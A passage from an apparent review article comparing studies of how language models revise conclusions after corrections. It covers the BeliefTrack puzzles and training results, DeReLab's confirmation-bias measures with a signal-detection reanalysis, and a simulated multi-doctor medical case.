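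One of the published Failed Stay cases is plainly a mistake in logic. The correct list contained only the "mountain or valley" rule, under which the middle number must be the highest or the lowest. The host had labelled (9, −3, −6) NO. The model correctly worked out that these numbers descend and so fail the rule, but it then eliminated the rule, even though a triple that fails the rule should be labelled NO. The model also identified that something must be wrong if no rules were left, but still answered with an empty list.

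The Failed Isolation rate should be read alongside the other two, because a very weak model could score well on it. A model that gets a puzzle wrong without the noise cannot have a Failed Isolation on that puzzle.

### How often models fail

In a pilot on 135 rule discovery examples with irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 46.7% of examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and GPT-5.2 in 20.0%. These are large models, though all older than GPT-6 Astra, and the puzzles stated all the relevant evidence explicitly. Because every example contained such remarks, the error rates don't distinguish difficulty revising conclusions from susceptibility to misleading hints.

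The main experiments used two much smaller open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the percentage of samples that showed each of the three kinds of failure, labelled "Stay", "Update" and "Isolation". The rows below each untreated model give the results with a more detailed prompt and after training on one of the two puzzles.

| Model and treatment | Rules: Stay | Rules: Update | Rules: Isolation | Circuits: Stay | Circuits: Update | Circuits: Isolation |
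|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| with prompt | 79.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 48.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| trained on rules | 0.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
| trained on circuits | 42.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| with prompt | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
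| trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

These numbers look worse than the models' performance on a typical attempt because Xu and colleagues ran each sample three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. For example, if a model fails 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, it passes all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so its reported failure rate would be about 49%.

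The same calculation in reverse converts Qwen3.5-9B's 60% failure rate on rule updates to about 26% per attempt, if attempts are independent and all samples are equally hard. Without those assumptions, the rate per attempt could be from 20%, if every failed sample failed only once, to 60%, if every failed sample failed all three times. The strict count is useful to someone who needs a reliable agent, but it isn't directly comparable with a revision rate from a test that runs each case once.

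Some of the samples are also small. The isolation tests for Qwen3.5-9B used 43 conversations per puzzle, so one conversation changes the rate by 2.3 percentage points.

Both models failed more often as the number of redundant turns grew and as a faulty item and its correction got further apart. Older conclusions may be harder to revise. But a longer conversation also gives the model more evidence to recheck, which makes the task harder even if a conclusion's age has no effect.

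For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rechecking may be the larger problem. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which a text gives Thursday as the day of a meeting and then corrects it to Monday. In eight of nine models, having stated the old value made the models favour it more in later predictions, even after the correction. The ratio of its probability to the correct value's was about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in a control text that used the old value for something else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the exception, and its predictions shifted away from the old value. Since it can discard a corrected day but fails 98% of BeliefTrack's updates, it probably struggles to test every candidate against the remaining evidence. Giving it only the currently valid evidence, in one message, would check this, because a failure there could not be caused by difficulty with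 revision.

### Prompting, training and steering

The detailed prompt covered nearly every step of the task: it told models to keep a set of valid evidence, ignore opinions, remove anything the host had corrected, and let excluded candidates return. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's six failure rates by a relative 18% on average, but four of the six rose for Qwen3.5-9B. The rise in failed rule updates, from 60% to 69%, could be due to chance, since there were only 100 samples, but the prompt clearly didn't solve the problem.

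Reinforcement learning worked much better. The researchers showed the model the full evidence up to a chosen turn, sampled eight answers, scored each one and adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score was the overlap in the last column of the (3, 8, 1) table, known as the Jaccard index:

reward = |Ŝₜ ∩ S*ₜ| / |Ŝₜ ∪ S*ₜ|

An answer with one rule missing therefore earned more than an answer with nothing right. When the researchers trained on rule discovery and rewarded only exact matches, the average failure rate across both puzzles was 24.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 31.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 15.2% and 18.1% with partial credit. On circuits, however, partial credit can reward an agent that only adds constraints. In the template with the discarded R3 reading, such an agent finds three of the five correct faults and earns 0.6. The same strategy earns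 nothing in rule discovery after a correction.

Across both models and both puzzles, training reduced failures by 70.9% on average. This is the mean of 24 relative reductions, so a drop from 60% to 8% counts as 86.7%. Failures fell by about 86.5% when a model was tested on the same puzzle it had trained on, with new rules or faults, and by about 55.2% when it was tested on the other puzzle.

That transfer is the best evidence that the models learned something general about tracking evidence, since knowing how a broken resistor behaves doesn't help with number rules. The transfer was uneven, with training on rules cutting circuit failures by about 69% and training on circuits cutting rule failures by only about 42%. After circuit training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed no circuit updates but still failed 74% of rule updates. Circuits may teach less because a model can look up each fault's readings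 in the prompt, while a candidate rule may require it to work out whether a sum is even and a product is negative. Rule corrections also always require an entirely new list, so a model trained on them gets no reward for patching the old one.

Training also made the models less easily swayed by irrelevant remarks, although the training data contained none. Their scores on GSM8K and MMLU, two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, barely changed.

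The researchers then tried to reproduce the effect without retraining, by steering the model's internal representations. They took cases that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, and compared the two models' activations just before the answer. The average difference gives a direction v. Adding a multiple of it to the original model's activations h at that point gives:

h′ = h + αv

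Steering reduced failures by 46.1% on average, but by about 73% on rules and only 19% on circuits. The researchers chose the layer and the strength α separately for each kind of failure, using the same rule examples on which they reported the results. They used the same settings on circuits, so 19% is the better estimate of how well steering works on new material. A comparison with steering in a random direction, like the one Okcu and colleagues made, would show how much of the reduction depends on the direction.

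The researchers also asked models to rank all the candidates at each turn. After a correction, restored hypotheses often stayed near the bottom of the original model's ranking. But sometimes the model ranked a correct hypothesis first and still left it off its list. In those cases, the model went wrong after it had worked out what the evidence favoured.

### From puzzles to open work

BeliefTrack's host always announces a correction and identifies the item it replaces. The instructions forbid revising old evidence without such an announcement. Open-ended work seldom provides one. In the outage case, nobody tells the agent to discard the colleague's message, so it has to infer from the log that the message was wrong.

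*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, gives an example close to the circuit puzzle. A model claims that Redis, a data store, has been evicting entries. A tool reading then shows Redis behaving normally, but the model still gives eviction as the cause in its final answer. To avoid this error, the model must first recognise that the reading contradicts its claim. BeliefTrack does this step for the model, so results from its puzzles may overestimate how well a model revises its conclusions in open-ended work.

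The puzzles also supply every candidate in advance, whereas an agent doing real tasks often considers only one interpretation and has no rejected alternatives to restore. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, testing Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks. The user's first request was ambiguous, and a later message clarified it. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded in 42.8% of tasks in this order and 50.0% when the clarification came first. The corresponding figures for Gemini-2.5-Flash were 45.7% and 55.4%.

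The clarification in these tasks didn't necessarily contradict anything the user had said, so an agent that had kept both readings open could have ruled one out without revising anything. The models needed to revise because they had committed to one reading too early, and they often patched the existing answer rather than rebuilding it. Lin and colleagues scored how much of the abandoned interpretation remained in the final output. The average was higher for coding (0.256) than for writing (0.125), probably because an early assumption in code shapes the interfaces and data structures that the rest of the code depends on. In a related comparison, models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but changed their behaviour in 86.4%.

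Asking a model to keep an explicit record of the task, as BeliefTrack does, can worsen results if the record allows only one interpretation. Adding such a ledger raised the contamination score from 0.177 to 0.295. In a small separate test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request lowered the score from 0.100 to zero and raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. This is consistent with the (3, 8, 1) example, where only rechecking every candidate gives the right answer. However, the evidence is weaker than BeliefTrack's because no program could compute the correct output, and Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the results, including its own.

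BeliefTrack's treatment of noise is hard to apply to real work. In the puzzles, a confident remark from the user is irrelevant by definition, so the agent should ignore it. But at work, a colleague who says she is certain the database failed may have seen it fail. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to filter out such remarks could become less responsive to legitimate feedback. A low Failed Isolation rate is therefore desirable only when the agent has good reason to ignore the remark.

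BeliefTrack also grades only what a model reports, so a model could restore the right fault to its list and still recommend replacing the wrong part. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, all six reports stayed correct in 66 of the 161 cases where the preferred move changed from optimal to suboptimal. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) likewise separates what a model reports from what it does next. Smaller models used a stated rate only in their estimates and a record of outcomes only when continuing the sequence. In larger models, the estimates and continuations were closer to each other.

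Some evidence suggests that the benefits of training can extend beyond the puzzles. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to propose number triples that might refute their current guess. The trained models also did better at finding which objects activate a machine. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with up to five retries after a wrong answer, the 8-billion-parameter model's final accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. The 32-billion-parameter model's gain, from 73% to 80%, was not statistically significant. Final accuracy includes problems solved at the first attempt, so it only partly measures self-correction. These models also learned to seek evidence rather than to restore hypotheses.

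Other researchers have trained agents' beliefs within longer tasks. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), the correctness of an agent's stated beliefs rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 during reinforcement learning, while its task reward rose from 0.55 to 0.78. Because the agent was trained with a combined reward, these results cannot show that better beliefs caused the better performance. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings scored 4.3 to 17.5 points higher when they were trained to update beliefs as well as choose actions.

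*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) found that agents trained to search fictional worlds also improved at real searches, although training on real Wikipedia pages gave better results on questions about Wikipedia. Training on BeliefTrack's artificial puzzles could therefore plausibly help an office agent, but the drop from 86.5% to 55.2% between two very similar puzzles suggests that the benefit would be smaller there. Running the trained models through the rounds in ClawArena's reversal matrix would test this directly.

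## DeReLab: supporting evidence compared with contrary evidence

A model that mishandles BeliefTrack's corrections might make just as many mistakes with evidence that supports its conclusion. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) compared responses to supporting and contrary evidence in *DERELAB*. They gave language models a series of facts about invented objects, some supporting a claim and some undermining it, and asked after each fact whether the claim still held. They were testing for confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what they already believe. Wason's participants showed the seeking part when they proposed triples that fitted their own guess. DeReLab's models don't choose their evidence, so the tests cover only how they respond to it.

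### From a graph to a conversation

A program first builds a graph whose points represent objects, classes and properties, and whose arrows represent facts and rules. The graphs come in three shapes. In default reasoning, each property in a chain generally implies the next, though an object can be an exception. In linear inheritance, a property passes from a broad class down through narrower ones unless something blocks it. Tree inheritance adds branches, and a fact about one branch should not affect an object on a neighbouring branch.

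The program then names the points and turns each arrow into a sentence. The names are made-up words such as "Zibber", because a model could answer questions about penguins from memory. When the researchers substituted real names in a separate check of seven models, accuracy on chains did not change consistently. All seven models did better on trees, with Gemma-4-12B rising from 65.9% to 90.1%, so unfamiliar names may add some difficulty of their own.

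An invented conversation in DeReLab's format shows how the tests work. The model is told that tools generally contain titanium, that things containing titanium generally rattle, and that the Zibber is a tool. When asked whether the Zibber rattles, it should first answer "yes". It then receives four facts, one at a time.

| New fact | Correct answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Zibber contains titanium. | Yes | Strengthens |
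| The Zibber is an exception to the rule that things containing titanium rattle. | No | Weakens |
| The Zibber is also blue. | No | None |
| The Zibber rattles. | Yes | Strengthens |

The program works out each answer from the facts released so far. It keeps only what lies on a path from the object to the property in question, then follows the remaining arrows outward from the object. A direct fact about the object overrides anything it inherits, so the fourth fact changes the answer back to "yes". If two inherited facts conflict, the more specific one overrides the other, as with penguins and birds. If neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown".

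Some default-reasoning conversations also include two experts, one more reliable than the other. Once the more reliable expert has asserted something, a denial from the other should not change the model's conclusion, so a model that accepted every new claim would fail these cases.

In default reasoning, the researchers also ask whether each new fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. Models must answer both questions with the label alone.

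### How the bias measures work

The bias gap uses only turns on which the model's previous answer was "yes", whether or not that answer was right:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after contrary facts

In the Zibber conversation, a model that always answered "yes" would be right after the first and fourth facts and wrong after the second, for a gap of 100 percentage points. The third fact doesn't count because it is irrelevant to the claim. A model that got everything right would have a gap of zero, but only its answers to the first two facts would count, since it had said "no" just before the fourth. A model that correctly switched to "no" but kept answering "no" after the fourth fact would also have a gap of zero, even though it failed to revise its answer.

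The odds ratio compares the same accuracies as odds. With S for supporting facts and C for contrary ones:

odds ratio = (S_right × C_wrong) / (S_wrong × C_right)

A value of 1 means no difference. GPT-5.1, which had the largest gap in default reasoning, was right after 97.0% of supporting facts and 3.5% of contrary ones:

(0.970 / 0.030) × (0.965 / 0.035) ≈ 32.3 × 27.6 ≈ 891

GPT-5.1's odds ratio was 891, but it was about 28 times as accurate with supporting facts as with contrary ones. Odds ratios grow very quickly when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, and if GPT-5.1 had got 5% of the contrary facts right, its ratio would have been 614. They can also rank models misleadingly. Gemma-4-31B has a higher odds ratio than Llama-3.1-70B (18.1 versus 13.2), although it handled 90.7% of contrary facts correctly and Llama only 14.9%. Gemma's ratio is high because it made almost no mistakes with supporting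 facts. Accuracy after contrary facts is more informative about revision than either summary.

The anchoring rate, whose name comes from research on human judgement, covers a whole section, meaning the part of a conversation about one question:

anchoring rate = (sections that end on the model's first answer, now wrong) / (sections where the correct answer differs between start and end)

The Zibber conversation wouldn't enter this calculation, because its correct answer is "yes" at both the start and the end. If the conversation stopped after the third fact, a model that still said "yes" would count as anchored, but one that had switched from "yes" to "unknown" would not, even though its answer would also be wrong.

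### Results for nine models

Sadhu and colleagues generated 900 conversations with 18,390 question turns, including 150 easy and 150 hard conversations for each graph shape. They tested nine models in ten configurations, because they ran Qwen3-32B both with and without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering). GPT-5-mini was the only other configuration with explicit reasoning. The table gives percentages, with gaps in percentage points, and combines the two kinds of inheritance.

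| Model | Default: right after supporting facts | Default: right after contrary facts | Default: gap | Default: anchoring | Inheritance: gap | Inheritance: anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 93.5 | 43.3 | 24.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 67.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 66.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 32.4 | 63.5 |
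| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 54.8 | 18.9 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 48.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 24.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0 | 86.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4 | 96.1 | −0.7 | 3.5 | 30.7 | 2.4 |

Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. GPT-5.1 answered 64.3% of the easy default-reasoning questions about the claim correctly, even though it almost never changed its answer from "yes" to "no" when it should have.

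The ten configurations and two types of reasoning give 20 combinations. GPT-5-mini made no errors after supporting facts in inheritance, which leaves its odds ratio undefined, so the researchers tested the other 19. They found a statistically significant bias in 17, after correcting for the number of tests. One of the 17 is Qwen3-32B with extended thinking in default reasoning, where the gap is only 0.8 points and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 0.8 to 1.5, includes 1, which would mean no bias. The same configuration's 6.5-point gap in inheritance was not significant, though the interval there, 2.1 to 7.6, excludes 1. The significance test uses one pair of turns per section, whereas the gap uses all of them, which may explain the mismatch. The gaps in the other 16 significant combinations range from 8 to 94 points. Scores barely varied across 20 newly generated sets of easy conversations,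 so the pattern is unlikely to depend on which graphs the program drew.

Five of the ten configurations had a larger gap in default reasoning than in inheritance, with the widest differences for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, and the other five had a larger gap in inheritance. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the larger gaps in default reasoning to its greater variety of updates, such as exceptions and disagreements between experts. But the instructions also differ. The inheritance instructions are to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the property for the object. The default-reasoning instructions list "yes", "no" and "unknown" without explaining when to use each.

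### Recognising contrary evidence without changing the answer

When given a contrary fact in default reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the fact as weakening the claim in 95.4% of cases, but answered correctly about the claim itself in only 20.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. According to Sadhu and colleagues, these models recognise that the new fact weakens the claim but still affirm it, a pattern they call "know-but-don't-output". Agents working with real data can likewise detect a problem without acting on it.

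For some models, though, the label "weakens" is poor evidence that they recognised a fact as weakening the claim. The researchers also recorded how often models gave this label to negative-sounding facts that changed nothing because the claim had already fallen. Llama-3.1-70B did so 83.9% of the time, almost as often as for facts that did weaken the claim. Qwen3-32B's rates were similarly close, at 78.6% and 80.3%. Both models seem to have been reacting to negative wording. GPT-5-mini mislabelled only 7.1% of the facts that changed nothing, so it could evidently distinguish them from facts that weakened the claim.

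GPT-5-mini's accuracy of 20.3% doesn't show whether it kept affirming the claim, because "unknown" counts as a wrong answer just as "yes" does. If it had mostly kept saying "yes", it should have ended many sections on its first answer, but its anchoring rate is 2%. It may have corrected itself a turn or two late, or moved from "yes" to "unknown".

The number of contrary turns in the analysis suggests that GPT-5-mini usually gave up its "yes" after a contrary fact. A model that stays on "yes" carries that answer into the next turn, so more of its turns qualify for the comparison. GPT-5.1 had 1,282 contrary turns and Qwen3-32B had 1,265. GPT-5-mini had 1,049, almost the same as the 1,050 for Qwen3-32B with extended thinking, which usually revised correctly. However, the count also depends on how often a model says "yes" in the first place.

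"Unknown" would be a defensible answer in some of these cases. Learning that the Zibber is an exception removes the reason to expect a rattle, but it doesn't show that the Zibber is silent. In AGM terms, a model that answers "unknown" has contracted its beliefs without adding the opposite claim. The expected answer is "no" because the instructions ask whether the information supports the claim, which is easy to confuse with whether the claim is true. In inheritance, where the instructions say when to answer "no", GPT-5-mini was right after 99.7% of contrary facts. The data are public, so anyone could check this explanation by counting GPT-5-mini's "yes" and "unknown" answers separately.

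### Reversing the questions

In the standard conversations, models judge whether the claim holds before they judge how the new fact affects it. A model that has just moved from "yes" to "no" could infer from its own answers that the fact weakened the claim. To test for this, Sadhu and colleagues asked six models about the fact's effect first.

| Model | "Weakens" correctly recognised, standard order (%) | Reversed order (%) | Bias gap, standard order | Reversed order |
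|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0 | 26.4 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88.7 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3 | 41.4 | 67.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 73.2 | 28.8 | −0.7 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 | 53.3 | 22.4 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0 | 34.9 | 59.7 | 84.0 |

Five of the six models became worse at recognising contrary facts, and Gemma-4-31B's score fell by about 70 points. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent recognition was rationalisation of an answer already given. This explanation fits Gemma-4-31B, which had usually answered "no" correctly, better than Qwen3-32B, which had done so on only 30.7% of these turns. A model justifying a "yes" would have little reason to describe the fact as weakening. Recognition of supporting facts also fell in five of the six models, so answering the effect question first may simply be harder.

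Neither GPT-5-mini nor Llama-3.1-70B took part in this experiment, so the two widest splits between recognition and revision remain untested.

Changing the standard order left the bias gap about the same or increased it in all six models. Gemma-4-MoE, which had shown no bias in default reasoning, developed a gap of 26 points.

### Extended thinking

With thinking enabled, Qwen3-32B's accuracy after contrary facts rose from 30.7% to 87.3%, and its anchoring rate in default reasoning fell from 48.3% to 3.2%. The gap between its accuracy with supporting facts and with contrary facts almost disappeared. About six-sevenths of that reduction came from higher accuracy with contrary facts, and the rest came from lower accuracy with supporting facts, which fell from 97.6% to 88.1%.

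This is the study's most encouraging result, since the underlying model was the same in both configurations. It also limits how far the other results apply to agents, which can usually reason before they act. But it comes from only one model. GPT-5-mini also reasoned explicitly, and it still had a 67-point gap in default reasoning. The two results may be compatible if many of GPT-5-mini's errors were "unknown".

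### Confirmation bias or a leaning towards "yes"

After a supporting fact the right answer is "yes", and after a contrary one it is usually "no". A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore show a bias gap even if it had no tendency to keep its earlier belief.

Signal-detection theory can separate a general leaning toward one answer from an inability to tell the cases apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Let H be the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is right, and F the share when it is wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

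- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of case better. A negative c means that it leans towards "yes".

In DeReLab, H is the accuracy after supporting facts. If every error after a contrary fact is a "yes", F is one minus the accuracy there, so:

bias gap = H − (1 − F) = H + F − 1

The gap therefore rises with every additional "yes", whatever the reason for it. A model that ignored the facts and said "yes" 80% of the time at random would have a gap of 60 points and a d′ of zero. Applying the formulas to the default-reasoning results gives these rough values:

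| Model | H | F | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.07 | −1.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.976 | 0.693 | 1.47 | −1.24 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.32 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.994 | 0.093 | 3.83 | −0.59 |

On these turns, GPT-5.1's answer was "yes" almost regardless of the new fact. Extended thinking made Qwen3-32B better at telling the cases apart and removed its leaning toward one answer. The table omits GPT-5-mini because counting its errors as "yes" would probably be wrong.

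The criterion shows that a model leans towards "yes" but not why. The model may prefer "yes" in general, or it may be keeping its previous answer, which was "yes" on every turn counted in the gap. Only turns that follow a "no" can distinguish these explanations, and Sadhu and colleagues exclude those turns from the gap.

| Previous answer | New fact | Correct answer | Model that always says "yes" | Model that always repeats itself | Counts towards the gap? |
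|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Supports the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Contradicts it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Supports the claim | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Contradicts it | No | Yes | No | No |

A model with confirmation bias should resist the supporting fact in the third row, because that fact contradicts its current conclusion. The existing conversations contain such turns, so testing this would require only a new analysis.

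Language models seem unlikely to have a general preference for the word "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five models, first as a choice between two options and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no form increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models still favoured "no" when asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, which has a bias gap in DeReLab. Dong and colleagues also found that 18 of 21 models said "yes" less often than they should when "yes" meant using a tool. They then reversed the wording, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for the word "no" accounted for most of the shortfall.

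In those experiments, however, the models had not answered "yes" to the same question immediately beforehand. DeReLab could use the same reversed wording by asking whether the Zibber is silent. The correct answer would then be "no" at first, and a contrary fact should change it to "yes".

Whether new evidence supports or opposes a claim may also matter, whatever the model believed before. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) had small models answer a logic question, then answer again after one premise changed. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the change added support for the claim and wrong every time it removed support or added a defeating fact. A model that only repeated its first answer would have failed whenever new support changed the right answer. But the main test had just 30 problems across four kinds of change, so each of these results rests on a handful of cases.

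In a much larger clinical experiment, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) varied the evidence and the earlier belief independently. They used records from 2,000 intensive-care patients and asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that each would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the model's previous estimate fixed and made the breathing measurements better or worse by matched amounts. Strongly worse readings raised the estimate by 45.2 percentage points on average, while strongly better ones lowered it by 25.6. Some of that difference arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. But after they adjusted for the available room, strongly worse readings still had the larger effect in all four groups of patients, which were divided by previous estimate. For patients the model had previously rated low-risk, this means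 it reacted more to strong contrary evidence than to strong supporting evidence. When the changes in the readings were subtle, better readings had a slightly larger effect after the adjustment.

When Zeng and Zhang raised the previous estimate shown to the model from 10% to 90% without changing the patient's current data, the model's new estimate rose by 26.2 points. A gap like DeReLab's could therefore reflect both a reaction to the direction of the evidence and a tendency to stay close to the earlier answer.

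That pull may depend on whether the model can see its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy. When the advice contradicted its choice, the model switched 85.0% of the time if it couldn't see its first answer and 39.2% if it could. With the answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes's rule warranted after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as far after supporting advice, the reverse of confirmation bias. Advice about a city's latitude is a different kind of evidence from an exception to a rule, but DeReLab's models can also see their earlier answers. Repeating DeReLab's conversations with those answers hidden would show how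 much of the gap comes from a model seeing its own "yes".

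## Whether early conclusions persist: a simulated medical case and chemistry experiments

Early information can sway people even when they know it is worthless, an effect called anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asking them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

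The order of evidence matters too. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch described a person to one group as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and read the same words to another group in reverse order. The group that heard the good qualities first formed a better impression of the person. Beliefs can also outlast the evidence for them. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people good or bad scores for distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores were invented. People given good scores still rated their own performance higher than people given bad scores rated theirs.

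An agent investigating the outage could show any of these effects. The colleague's message might leave the agent's final estimate lower than the log supports, or the agent might have reached a different answer if it had read the log first. It might also withdraw the four-minute figure but still deny the refund, even though that figure was the only support for the denial. DeReLab's anchoring rate counts only cases where the final answer exactly matches the first, so it would miss an estimate that moved only partway toward what the log supports.

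### Doctors who share a medical record

*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated medical case to study how agents form beliefs and what changes them. The patient is a seven-year-old girl who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Her symptoms fit PANDAS, a proposed disorder in which a strep infection triggers psychiatric symptoms through the immune system. Doctors have disagreed for decades about whether infections cause such cases, often along specialty lines.

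GPT-4o plays a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist. At each appointment, one of these doctors talks to an agent playing the girl's parent, then adds observations, diagnosis codes, an assessment and a plan to a medical record that later doctors can read. Another agent holds the laboratory results and releases one only if a doctor has ordered a suitable test. After each appointment, the researchers ask the doctor whether an infection triggered the illness. They keep the question and answer out of the record so that neither can influence the next doctor. The researchers can replay the case with one thing changed.

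Once a note was in the record, it strongly influenced later doctors, even when new evidence contradicted it. A diagnosis code could outweigh findings that didn't fit it. Hiding the early notes reduced this effect, but Moore and colleagues don't report the size of the effect or of the reduction. Hiding a note also removes the observations in it, so a cleaner test would hide only the diagnosis codes and the assessment and leave the symptoms and test results visible.

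Doctors changed their minds most reliably when the parent or a prompt pointed out a contradiction and made them address it, though the evidence for this is also qualitative. In the published excerpt, the parent asks why nobody has tested for strep when the girl had a sore throat a few weeks before. The paediatrician replies that guidelines advise against testing without current symptoms, and does not openly change position. Someone who points out a contradiction also saves the agent from having to notice it, as BeliefTrack's host does by announcing each correction.

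To test the effect of order, Moore and colleagues ran a series of 16 appointments with the three specialists in each of the six possible orders, three times each. The paediatrician saw the girl at the start, between specialists and at the end. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a strong belief that an infection was responsible, scores ranged from 3 to 8. The paediatrician's belief rose significantly when the rheumatologist went first, but not when either of the others did. It was lower when the girl had seen the other two specialists but not the rheumatologist.

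These differences could arise even if the agents didn't give early opinions too much weight, because changing the order of the specialists can also change what evidence the next doctor sees. A laboratory result enters the record only after some doctor orders the test. The agents also changed their beliefs during the case. Neurologists began with the lowest scores, but by their last appointments all the specialists were more inclined to blame an infection, which the researchers attribute to the accumulating evidence.

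All 18 runs used the same invented patient and the same model. The doctors in each run shared a record, so their scores are not independent. A larger study with a hundred runs of each order would cost roughly $400, based on the reported cost of about $0.69 for a 15-appointment run.

The doctors' first opinions also came partly from their instructions. The published instructions for the paediatrician describe someone who is cautious about overdiagnosis, and list a study with the comment "Reinforces your caution". An agent that stays sceptical may therefore just be following its instructions. And because the dispute over PANDAS is unresolved, no answer counts as correct, so the simulation can show that a doctor kept a belief but not that the doctor should have dropped it. Some of the reasoning was plainly wrong, however. The neurologist kept citing a 2008 study as a refutation, although Moore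 and colleagues say it was not one. Agents also often treated a failure to find an effect as proof that there was none, though a reminder in their shared instructions reduced this error.

### When the question changes the belief

Moore and colleagues also varied how they asked the paediatrician agent about the diagnosis, without changing the clinical facts. In the standard version, the agent picked a label such as "skeptical", "neutral" or "believes". In a second, it listed its top ten diagnoses and named the most likely. In a third, it gave both the list and the label. Separately, they kept the standard question but gave every agent a bulletin in which the American Academy of Pediatrics recognised infection-triggered syndromes as a research focus.

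| Appointment | Label only | Label only, after the bulletin | Likeliest diagnosis | List, then label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Sceptical | Viral pharyngitis | Sceptical |
| 2 | Sceptical | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | Neutral | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | Neutral | PANDAS | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | Believes | PANDAS | Believes |

PANS is a broader category than PANDAS, covering sudden cases with various triggers. The paediatrician seems to have barely revised its view in 15 appointments if we look only at its label, but its leading diagnosis had changed by the second appointment.

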